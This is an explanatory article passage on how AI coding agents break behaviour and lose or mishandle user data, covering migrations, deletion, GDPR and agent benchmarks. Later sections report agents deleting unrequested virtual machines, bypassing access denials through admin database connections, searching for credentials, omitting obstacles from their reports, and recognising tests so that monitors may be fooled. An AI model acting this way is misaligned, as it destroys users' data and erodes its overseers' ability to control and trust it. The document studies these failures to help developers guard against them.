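| Read the `display_name` of account 3 | Maria del Carmen Ruiz | A rename that empties the column |
| Open private recipe 7 as another user | The app refuses | Code that does not recognise the old status value |
| Open recipe 2, save it unchanged and read it again | The same ingredients | A form that replaces unreadable text with an empty list |
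| Open the photo and note of recipe 5 | The original photo and text | A changed folder or a changed way of decrypting notes |

Row counts alone would miss four of these five mistakes. Testing upgrades from old versions matters too, because the botched rename from `full_name` to `display_name` shows up only in the upgrade from 0.3. Later databases already have the new column. The test will still pass if someone has replaced the encryption key on the live server, because it uses its own key. To catch that, the app could decrypt a known value each time it starts and stop if the result is wrong.

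For the Android version, Room can export every schema as a file to keep in Git, and its test helper recreates old databases from those files. The Android Developers guide warns that the helper verifies only the schema, so developers must check the data themselves. The guide's own examples barely check it. One inserts a user called John Doe and checks only that the table has at least one row, so a migration that erased the name would pass. The example that runs all the migrations starts from a database with no rows.

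The developer can delete the 0.3 file once no phone and no backup still has that version. The laptop prototype needs no upgrade test.

### How often agents break working behaviour

Researchers have measured how often coding agents break existing behaviour over a series of changes, though in code rather than stored data. The largest of these studies, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), turned 280 stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects into chains of 20 requests each. The agent started a new conversation for each request, working from the code the previous request had left, and hidden tests checked both the new feature and the earlier ones. Ten models tried each chain eight times.

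On average, 51% of attempts ended with all tests passing. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 67%. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a test that had previously passed, usually one for a feature it had built earlier in the chain. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed ever passed again.

In one failure, GPT-5.6 assumed that nothing depended on recent code, which is similar to the reasoning that puts beta data at risk. It had to extend some code and checked the project's history for anything it needed to keep compatible. The code was new in the latest commit, so the agent decided that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" (a decorator is code that wraps a function) and redesigned the code. Two tests from an earlier request then failed.

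Earlier studies with other designs also found frequent breakage. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models develop real projects through up to 20 rounds of changes, in 100 tasks that each covered an average of 233 days of history. Most models avoided breaking any passing test in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, while two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. The agents were not allowed to run tests, which probably made their results worse than in normal use. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents work through 98 larger steps in seven projects. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in continuous work. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but regressions accumulated. SWE-EVO, a benchmark from December 2025, has agents implement whole releases, but as Deng and colleagues note, it resets the code before each task, so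 an agent's mistakes don't carry over to later tasks.

A later task may also fail because it is harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes by running the same task twice, once on the developers' code and once on code the agent had already changed. The study ran five agent programs with two fairly small models on 100 three-step episodes from 50 Python projects, producing 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents completed the new task with all earlier tests passing in 33.6% of runs on the developers' code and 19.6% of runs on their own. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed earlier tests before the new task began, partly because the agent had never solved the earlier task. Only 1.9% of the runs on that failing code ended with all tests passing. When the agent's code did pass the earlier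 tests, agents did no worse on it than on the developers' code.

Agents' own checks did little to prevent mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, yet 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% overall. When the researchers asked models to judge finished code, the models were right 53% of the time, so it is less surprising that five AI reviewers approved SAM's migration. Outside information helped more. Telling agents that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the work, raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%.

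Giving agents more specific information may help further. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave agents a map of which tests depended on the code they were changing, and regressions fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. With general instructions to write tests first, the rate rose to 9.94%. These results come from small models working on single tasks, so the figures may not carry over to stronger agents. They suggest that giving an agent the upgrade test itself would work better than a general reminder to test carefully.

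None of these studies checks whether stored data survives. Cuadron and Gupta's grader receives only the project's Git folder, and Pan and colleagues carry forward only the repository from one task to the next. The other studies score agents by the projects' test suites. An agent could empty a database outside the repository between two requests without losing points. The percentages therefore measure broken tests, not lost or unreadable rows, and don't show how often an agent's update would fail on the recipe app's older recipes.

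## Deleting personal data completely and only when intended

The upgrade test counts any missing row as a fault, but a user's personal data should be gone after they delete their account. Deletion can fail by removing data that should stay or by keeping data that should go. An agent trained only to avoid deletion would still make the second mistake, because leaving every row in place would count as success.

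People also fail to delete data that should go and delete data that should stay. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) reports how often this happened at Facebook. For a few months in 2019, Instagram developers could create new kinds of links between stored items, such as the link between a photo and the people tagged in it, without specifying what should happen on deletion. Forty developers created 70 kinds of links and handled deletion unprompted for only 20% of them. When the company's tools required a choice, an expert agreed with 326 of 334 choices. Of the eight mistakes, five would have kept data that should go and three would have deleted data that should stay.

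The researchers attribute the omissions to a lack of feedback. Code that fails to delete data produces no error, and teams often add deletion as a requirement only after building the core of a feature. Much pre-release software is at that stage. The figures come from human developers at one company, so they don't show how often agents make the same mistake.

### One "delete my account" request

Suppose that by version 0.6 the recipe app has photos, comments, shared cookbooks, a search engine, a newsletter and an analytics service. The user with account 4217 presses "Delete my account". This person has written twelve recipes, commented on other people's, and owns a cookbook to which three relatives have added recipes of their own. In the main database, the deletion could look like this:

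```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE cookbooks SET owner_id = 5120 WHERE owner_id = 4217;
DELETE FROM comments WHERE user_id = 4217
  OR recipe_id IN (SELECT id FROM recipes WHERE user_id = 4217);
DELETE FROM recipes WHERE user_id = 4217;
DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 4217;
COMMIT;
```

The `UPDATE` transfers the cookbook to one of the relatives. If the agent had set the foreign keys to cascade deletes from accounts to cookbooks and from cookbooks to recipes, deleting this account would also delete the relatives' recipes. The code must read the names of the photo files before it deletes the rows, because only those rows record which files belonged to this person.

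The other copies are outside the main tables:

| Where the data is | What stays if the code handles only the main tables | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photos | Files whose web addresses still work | Deleting each file by name |
| Search index | Titles and text that still appear in search results | A delete request to the search engine, followed by its internal clean-up |
| Caches | Ready-made copies of recipe pages | Clearing the cache or letting it expire |
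| Logs | Email and network addresses, sometimes whole requests | A short retention period |
| Analytics | A history of the person's actions in the app | The provider's deletion function |
| Outside services | A newsletter subscriber who keeps getting mail | A deletion request to each service |
| Backups | Everything | Expiry, and repeating the deletion after any restore |

Personal data can be hard to delete completely from a search engine. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, examined the widely used search engine Elasticsearch. Its delete commands only mark a document as deleted, and the engine removes the contents at some later time. It has no command for removing one person's data from its caches, transaction log or snapshots (full backups). The researchers wrote about 450 lines of code to clean all of these. On a 33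 GB collection, clearing the caches cut the engine's speed to 50–60% of normal for several seconds, and restoring a snapshot and writing a new one took about 12 minutes each. The recipe app could avoid most of this work by rebuilding its index from the remaining recipes, since 85,000 recipes are very little data for a search engine.

A developer who uses an outside service depends on somebody else's deletion code. *CanaryTrap* (2020) gave Facebook apps a bait email address and later asked their makers to delete it. Of 87 apps, 49 sent at least one email after the request, and 13 of those had confirmed the deletion. The study is old, but the mistake is easy to make. Sun and colleagues cite a Swedish reprimand of Rebtel Networks, which kept sending marketing emails after agreeing to erase the address.

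A developer can test the whole deletion process with a made-up word such as "quincelbury". They put the word in a test account's name, a recipe, a comment and a photo's file name, delete the account through the app, and then search every system in the table for the word. Only backups should still contain it. The developer should also confirm that a second test account's recipe, stored in the first account's cookbook, still exists.

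### Soft delete, hard delete and anonymisation

A soft delete marks the row as deleted but keeps it, while a hard delete removes it. Anonymisation keeps the row but removes whatever identifies the person.

| Method | Command for account 4217 | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | `UPDATE users SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 4217;` | All the data, hidden only from code that checks the marker |
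| Hard delete | `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 4217;` with the related rows | Copies in logs, backups and outside services |
| Anonymisation | `UPDATE users SET display_name = 'Deleted user', email = 'x4217@example.invalid' WHERE id = 4217;` | The recipes, notes and comments, which may still identify the person |

Soft deletion is useful for a short time, because a user may regret the decision or someone else may have got into the account. Facebook's deletion system keeps deletions reversible for a while, and Cohn-Gordon and colleagues report that this helped recover wrongly deleted data in tens of incidents. But an app that only marks data as deleted hasn't erased it. Brico Privé, a French online shop, deactivated accounts on request but kept the data. Sun and colleagues report that the French regulator called this incomplete deletion and fined the company €500,000. In *Obtaining personal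 data and asking for erasure* (2016), researchers revived 5 of the 56 app accounts they had tried to delete.

For the recipe app, a reasonable arrangement is a soft delete at once and a hard delete 14 days later. A scheduled job would do the second part, and if it breaks, nobody will notice from the website. This query should always return zero:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM users WHERE deleted_at < now() - interval '15 days';
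```

Hard deletion can be difficult when a database uses personal data as keys. The French retailer Carrefour and the Danish taxi firm Taxa had trouble deleting email addresses and phone numbers for this reason. According to Sun and colleagues, regulators did not accept this as an excuse and ordered the companies to redesign their databases. The recipe app identifies accounts by number, so it avoids the problem as long as no agent tries to simplify the schema by making `email` the primary key.

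The `ON DELETE SET NULL` setting causes a less obvious failure. An agent trying to avoid losing recipes might choose it for `recipes.user_id`. Deleting the account then leaves the person's twelve recipes without an owner, like the app's 200 starter recipes. The person's public recipes could then appear among the starter recipes that every new user sees.

Anonymisation appeals to developers who want to keep their statistics or avoid gaps in a discussion. EU data protection law no longer applies to information if nobody can identify the person. This is hard to achieve with free text. Changing the author's name to "Deleted user" does little to anonymise a recipe titled "Grandma Ilse's plum cake" with a note about Ilse's diabetes. In 2019 the Danish regulator acted against a taxi company that had anonymised nine million ride records but kept enough other detail for someone to reconstruct them.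 For the recipe app, deleting the recipes and keeping a monthly count of people who cooked something would be simpler and safer.

### A migration that brings back 300 people

Of the app's 10,000 accounts, suppose 300 are soft-deleted. Their rows have a date in `deleted_at`, and the site shows only the other 9,700. In version 0.7, an agent moves the account details into a new table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE profiles (
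  user_id       bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  email         text NOT NULL,
  display_name  text
);
INSERT INTO profiles
  SELECT id, email, display_name FROM users;
```

The old code excluded deleted users with `WHERE deleted_at IS NULL`. The new table has no such column, so the new code leaves out the condition, and all 300 deleted users reappear. Their names come up in search, their old passwords work again, and the next newsletter goes to them.

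| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Names that match the old table | – | 10,000 |
| People the site shows | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Both of the obvious checks, which would expose a lost row or an emptied column, pass, so an agent that has learned to look for missing data would report no problems with the migration. A library that automatically hides soft-deleted rows may not help either, because a migration written in plain SQL bypasses it.

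The simplest repair is to give `profiles` a `deleted_at` column and copy the deletion dates into it. If the migration copied only the 9,700 active accounts, people still within their 14 days could no longer cancel the deletion once a later migration dropped the old columns. The scheduled job would also not find the 300 accounts marked for deletion in `profiles`, so their recipes and photos might never be deleted.

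The upgrade test should therefore include an account deleted through the old version of the app. After the upgrade, its owner must not be able to log in, search must not find it, and its deletion date must be unchanged.

Regulators have dealt with related failures. Sun and colleagues classify 15 decisions as involving missing or faulty deletion functions. Some of these concerned companies that switched to new software and could then no longer delete their older data. The paper does not describe a case in which a migration dropped the marker.

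### Old backups and erased people

A hard delete doesn't remove data from earlier backups. Suppose the developer takes a backup on 1 March, and 40 people have their accounts erased over the next nine days. On 10 March an agent wipes the live database, and the developer restores the backup, which brings back all 40 accounts and their private notes.

To prevent this, the developer can keep a separate list of completed erasures:

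```sql
CREATE TABLE completed_erasures (
  user_id    bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  erased_at  timestamptz NOT NULL
);
```

The list has to be outside the database it protects. Otherwise the restore would replace it with the version from 1 March, which lacks all 40 entries. After a restore, the developer goes through these steps before letting users in:

1. Keep the app, its scheduled jobs and its mail disconnected from the restored database.
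2. Run the normal deletion code for every account on the list, including its files and search entries.
3. Check that no number on the list still occurs in `users` or `recipes`.
4. Set the counter for new account numbers above the highest number the app has ever issued.
5. Reconnect the app.

Step 4 prevents the developer from deleting the wrong person's data. Suppose account 10,020 signed up on 3 March and had its data erased on 5 March. The restore on 10 March also resets the account-number counter to its 1 March value, so a new user may soon receive the number 10,020. At the next restore, the developer would use the list to delete data and erase that user's recipes. Random identifiers, which the app never issues twice, avoid this problem.

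People who have asked for deletion but are still within their 14 days need similar protection, because the restored backup may lack their `deleted_at` dates. The developer can record those requests in a second table beside the first.

The list should contain as little as possible. Sun and colleagues mention a Belgian reprimand for storing too much information about erasure requests in logs. An account number and a date are enough, and the developer can delete each entry once no remaining backup contains that person's data.

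The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepts this general approach. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) notes that changing a backup is not always advisable, and that organisations should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them to restored systems. Backups should still expire. Facebook's policy in 2020, for example, was to keep deleted data in backups for up to 90 days. Organisations can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes the copies in every backup unreadable at once, provided the same backups don't contain the key.

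### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), applies to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer services to people there. It places the duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The recipe app's controller is its developer, even if an AI agent wrote the code.

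Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

- the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and there is no other legal basis for using the data;
- the person objects to the use, and no overriding reason justifies it;
- the controller has used the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
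- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Somebody who closes a recipe account will usually meet the first ground, and often the second.

The right to erasure has five exceptions. A controller may keep data as far as it is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or official task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. If the app sold subscriptions, tax law would probably require the developer to keep the invoices, but that would not justify keeping the recipes. The deletion code therefore has to treat tables differently, and an agent cannot tell from the schema which ones the developer must keep for tax purposes.

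Losing data can also break the law. Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration", unauthorised disclosure or access. An agent that wipes 10,000 accounts by mistake can therefore cause a breach even if no outsider sees the data. The reappearance of the 300 people may also be a breach, because the site discloses data they had asked it to remove.

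Article 33 requires the controller to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the agent wipes the database on Monday afternoon and the developer notices at nine on Tuesday morning, the period ends at nine on Friday morning. The controller must also record every breach, including those that need no notification. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If a backup restores the wiped data within an hour, the breach would probably need only the internal record. Publishing the private health notes of people who had left the app would be much more serious.

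These notification rules may change. Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR* explains a proposal to require notifying the authority only of high-risk breaches and to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position and would enter negotiations, so the 72-hour rule remained in force.

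The articles make no exception for beta software, and the regulation's exemption for purely personal or household activity would not cover an app open to 10,000 people. Promises to testers can make the developer's obligations stricter. If the sign-up page says that all test accounts will end on 1 March, keeping them until June is hard to justify. The laptop prototype is outside the law because its users are invented, so it contains no personal data.

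Section 1798.105 of the California Consumer Privacy Act also gives people a right to deletion, but the act covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as yearly revenue of about $26.6 million or buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. The recipe app would almost certainly be too small. California's rules let a covered business postpone deleting data from a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose. The EU has no equally explicit rule, and the EDPB is still considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

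### What regulators have found

During 2025, 32 European authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. Seventeen authorities found organisations whose procedure for erasure requests was missing or incomplete. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adds that small organisations with few requests are unlikely to have anything in place. Most developers of beta apps would be small and receive few requests.

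Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups, which many organisations excluded from erasure by default without giving a reason. Some organisations let users close an account or delete a profile but kept the data in their internal systems, believing that they had complied. Others relied on anonymisation that only partly masked the data. The sample is not representative, since each authority chose whom to ask and many organisations did not reply. It probably makes erasure practices look better than they generally are, because organisations without any procedure had a reason not to reply.

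Sun and colleagues analysed the 205 enforcement decisions from the GDPR's first five years that cite Article 17. In 54 of them the organisation never answered the deletion request, and in 25 it answered late. Only five decisions concerned failure to pass a deletion on to other systems, and only three concerned database constraints. These technical failures may be underreported, because a person who gets no reply knows it and can complain, whereas hardly anyone can find out that their recipes are still in a search engine's snapshot. In 17 cases, organisations had told people that the deletion was complete when they had done nothing. An agent could make the recipe app do the same by having it show "Your account has been deleted" after setting a marker that no job ever acts on.

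About 55% of the decisions carried no fine. Small organisations do get fined, but the amounts can be modest. For example, the EDPB mentions a Dutch fine of €6,000 for a company that ignored removal requests and had no method for handling them.

Many apps make requesting deletion harder than necessary. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) examined 25 mental health apps and found that only eight offered deletion inside the app. Fifteen accepted requests only by email, so users had to leave a written record that they had used a therapy app.

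### Real user data in development databases

The quickest way to get realistic test data is to copy the live database. Testing on a copy protects users' live data from stray commands, but the copy is another full set of personal data, usually protected by weaker passwords and with no set deletion date. If a user later asks for erasure, the deletion code will not remove their data from the copy.

A coding agent can also leak personal data from the copy. If it investigates a bug by running `SELECT * FROM recipes LIMIT 50`, the results, including private notes, become part of its conversation. They go to the company that runs the model, and the agent program may save them in a transcript on the developer's laptop. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025) notes that developers worry about sensitive data leaking through outside models. Some avoid pasting in real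 code for that reason, but an agent with a connection string can read the data without anyone pasting it.

An agent may also carry details from one session to another. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, notes that ChatGPT's saved memories, chats, files and connected apps must each be deleted separately. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether commercial assistants still revealed personal details after users had deleted everything in memory. In one test condition, the leakage rate was 26.7% for ChatGPT, 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. These are general assistants that had learned about their own users, so the rates do not apply to a coding agent that has read a database, but they do show that deleting an assistant's memories does not always stop it from revealing what it learned.

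For most work, invented data is better. The agent can ask the live database for facts about its contents without reading anybody's text:

```sql
SELECT max(length(title)) AS longest_title,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE user_id IS NULL) AS without_owner,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE body IS NULL) AS without_text
FROM recipes;
```

A script can then generate recipes with the same awkward features. If a bug appears only with the real rows, the developer can make a masked copy by replacing the names and email addresses and emptying the private notes, then delete the copy after a week. Replacing the email addresses also stops a test run from sending a newsletter to 10,000 people. The masked copy is still not anonymous, because the recipes themselves may name people, so the copy belongs on the list of places to search when someone asks for their data to be erased.

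### Studies of privacy in model-written code

No published study seems to have tested coding agents on deletion across a schema change. A few have looked at neighbouring questions.

The closest study is *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* by Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), which covers data minimisation, the principle that software should collect and keep no more personal data than it needs. They derived 31 coding guidelines from examining 1,114 open-source Android apps and 9,875 apps from a larger archive. They then wrote 30 requests for complete Android apps, three for each of ten privacy topics, without mentioning privacy. Three models and the coding tool Cursor carried out the requests, once as written and once with the guidelines added.

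| System | Risky practices, request alone | of which backup | of which retention | With the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59 | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 57 | 28 | 5 | 0 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the models can write compliant code but do not do so unless told to. The drop to zero supports this, but the same researchers wrote the guidelines and judged the results, the sample is small, and they report no test of whether the apps still worked. Newer models may also do better without the guidelines than the tested models did.

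Backup accounts for between two fifths and half of each total. The researchers consider it risky for an app to leave Android's automatic backup on without limiting what it covers. An agent could meet their criterion by switching backup off. In a phone version of the recipe app, that would remove a copy of the private notes from the cloud, but a user whose phone broke would lose every recipe stored only on it. The better solution, which the guidelines also allow, is to back up the recipes and exclude passwords and access tokens.

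The retention figures concern how long data stays on the phone, for example whether the app ever clears old records. They come closest to measuring deletion, but they don't show whether deleting an account removes the user's data from every table. The models had few good examples to learn from, because only 5.7% of the 9,875 apps contained any explicit clean-up code, and most of that code cleared caches.

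*GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) has over 1,900 examples of code that breaches particular GDPR articles. It tests whether models and other tools can find the breaches, not whether they avoid writing them. A tool that does well on it might still be useful for reviewing deletion code.

Facebook's experience suggests requiring a decision about deletion whenever somebody creates a new kind of data, a rule that would suit agents as well as people. Its system compared each decision with what the surrounding data implied and flagged those that looked wrong. It could infer the deletion behaviour for about three quarters of links between items, and was correct 95% of the time. The recipe app would need only a much simpler check, which could reject any migration that adds a table with a `user_id` column unless the deletion code and the test with the made-up word also cover that table.

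A proper test of agents would catch both missed deletions and unintended ones. It would start with a database that holds active accounts, soft-deleted accounts and a list of erased accounts. The agent would get an ordinary request, such as moving the profiles to a new table, with no mention of privacy. Afterwards, a script would check that every active user's data was intact, that the soft-deleted accounts were still hidden and due for removal, and that restoring an old backup did not bring back any account on the list.

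## How often coding agents destroy data in tests and in use

The recipe app's developer wants to know how likely an agent is to wipe the 10,000 accounts during ordinary work. Published rates of harmful behaviour by coding agents range from less than one task in 1,000 to more than half of all tasks, mostly because researchers choose different kinds of tasks. Some build a trap into every task, while others sample everyday work, where traps are rare.

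### Overwriting a user's changes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes a test of whether an agent destroys somebody else's work while doing its own. The testers give the agent a normal task and plant user changes and data in the project where the agent could easily overwrite them. Suppose the recipe app's developer is halfway through rewording the sign-up page and hasn't committed the new text. An agent that restores the page from Git to get a clean start would destroy the new text. Git has no copy of uncommitted text, just as it has no copy of database rows.

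GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, of which Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest.

| Model | Left the user's changes alone | Left them alone and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. OpenAI calls Sol's score slightly lower. *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, calls this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". Which description fits depends on the number of tasks, which OpenAI doesn't give. A five-point gap could easily be chance with 200 tasks, but not with 2,000. The models may also have worked under different conditions. OpenAI used to add cautious instructions to the prompt for this test, but dropped them for GPT-5.6 because it had trained the caution into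 the model.

An agent that did nothing would score 1.0 in the first column, so the second column measures how often an agent finished the task without damage. Sol and GPT-5.5 tie on this measure. In the other 56% of runs, GPT-5.5 more often left the user's changes alone and failed the task, while Sol more often destroyed the changes. Sol's kind of failure is worse on a live database, because somebody can retry a failed task but may not be able to recover lost data.

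### Replaying real coding work

A test with planted changes can't show how often harm occurs in everyday work. To estimate that, OpenAI replays its own employees' coding sessions with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has the fuller account of the method:

1. The researchers select past tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent must have used at least one tool, and the conversation and project files must still be recoverable.
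2. They keep the conversation as it was up to the last turn. The new model then produces that turn, including any commands.
3. Another model stands in for the outside systems and writes their responses. It can run code in a reconstructed copy of the project to make the responses realistic.
4. A monitoring model judges the new turn from the agent's written reasoning and assigns a severity from 0 to 4.

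Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. A severity 3 rate therefore includes behaviour other than deleting data. Severity 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither Sol nor Astra reached it in the replays.

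OpenAI also monitors how its employees use the models, and in one case a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them under those names in one place, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be gone. An agent would make the same mistake with a database if it was supposed to drop `recipes_backup`, couldn't find it and dropped `recipes_old` instead.

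In the July card, OpenAI shows the rates in a chart and writes only that Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 and that the absolute rates were low. The longest bar, for Sol, is 0.00251, or about one task in 400. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives this as the share of all tasks with a severity 3 action. Mowshowitz reads it as the rate for a single category, circumventing restrictions. If Mowshowitz is right, the combined rate for all categories is at least as high and probably higher. Neither article gives a number for GPT-5.5.

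For the September card, the researchers ran Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 54,218 tasks:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above (34 versus 73). If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would occur in well under 1 in 1,000 comparisons, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The two cards are hard to compare, though. Sol's rate in September is about half the highest rate charted in July, even though OpenAI had increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11, so the tasks or the monitor must have changed enough to account for the difference.

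It is harder to tell whether Astra behaved better or only looked better to the monitor. The monitor judged reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra also suspected more often that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better than usual. After the researchers removed every task in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. Removing those tasks doesn't account for suspicions that the models didn't write down.

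Deletion is probably less affected by this than other misbehaviour. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor could usually recognise a highly destructive action from the action alone, so it should be able to recognise a dropped table even when the reasoning before it is vague.

The larger gap in OpenAI's method is honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that it catches behaviour whose reasoning looks guilty and filters out other failures. Wisp's agent emptied a production database with a command it had described as a read-only check. A monitor looking for agents that knowingly exceed their instructions might not have flagged that session. The simulation could also miss the loss. Unless the stand-in model accounted for `prisma migrate diff` wiping the shadow database, it would return a harmless list of differences, and nobody reading the result would see that data had been lost.

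OpenAI tested the realism of the simulation by showing a judging model the real session beside the simulated one. The judge picked the Astra simulation as the real session 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the sessions come from employees of an AI company working on its internal systems, and OpenAI recommends using the results more as a signal of internal risk than as a measure of what happens to outside users.

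Some of Astra's 34 flags would worry a developer with a live database. In one, the user asked for fake users in a staging workspace for testing. The application denied access, so Astra opened an administrative connection and created the memberships directly in the database. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and the PocketOS deletion was possible because the agent there had found a credential by searching.

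OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those with agent work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A developer who relies on the agent's closing message might therefore not learn that a copying step in a migration had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that this makes equal scores a sign of decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

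### Destructive actions in simulated workplaces

OpenAI also tested its models in realistic office applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. The testers made the instructions ambiguous and placed similar items side by side, but every task had a safe way to finish. They ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent should get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

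| Harmful outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, the rate of destructive actions was 2.9% with Sol and 0.0% with Astra. With the policy, Sol's rate was also 0.0%, so on this one measure a few written instructions lowered the rate as much as a new generation of model did.

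A result of 0.0% doesn't rule out a real risk, and the possible size of that risk depends on the number of tasks. A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *n* tries, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. That limit is 0.6% after 500 tasks with no destructive action, and 0.006% after 50,000. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks alongside these results. The applications also differ from a database. Deleting the wrong contact in a sales program is similar to deleting the wrong row, but no task in an email program corresponds to a schema change that empties a column.

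Another test in the same card more closely resembles a migration tool stopping with a warning. It starts just after the agent hits a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and the agent fails if it looks for another way to complete the task. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the additional controls that users normally have. Still, 19% is high for an agent that may be working when Prisma blocks a deletion and may know the flag that overrides the block.

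### Anthropic's tests of destructive actions

Anthropic has its own test for destructive actions in production settings and also replays Claude Code sessions with newer models. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the final version of Mythos attempted a destructive action in 0.3% of the production cases and was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in the replayed sessions. Other second-hand figures for Anthropic's models are 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

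The 0.3% and 0.8% figures may come from different versions of the model or different scoring methods, and neither is reliable enough to use in calculations. Both are consistent with a steep fall in the rate from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Neither figure measures the rate in ordinary work, because a test of destructive actions has to include something the agent can destroy.

The same analysis suggests that a model can behave better on average and still do more harm when it fails, because people give a more capable model more freedom and rely on it more. This seems right for a project like the recipe app. If the rate of destructive actions falls to a tenth of what it was, a developer who only let the old model work on a laptop prototype may let the new one work unattended on the live database. Accidents are then rarer, but each one deletes the recipes of 10,000 people instead of wasting ten seconds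 of one developer's time.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes an experiment in which researchers strengthened patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to emotions or character traits. Strengthening patterns for peacefulness and relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Patterns for frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. In ordinary transcripts, too, the positive patterns were unusually strong just before destructive actions. However, strongly amplifying a pattern for "unsafe/risky code" made the model less destructive, so the results don't support a simple reading. The experiment does suggest that some destructive actions happen because the model skips checking, rather than because it checks and reaches the wrong conclusion.

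### SABER

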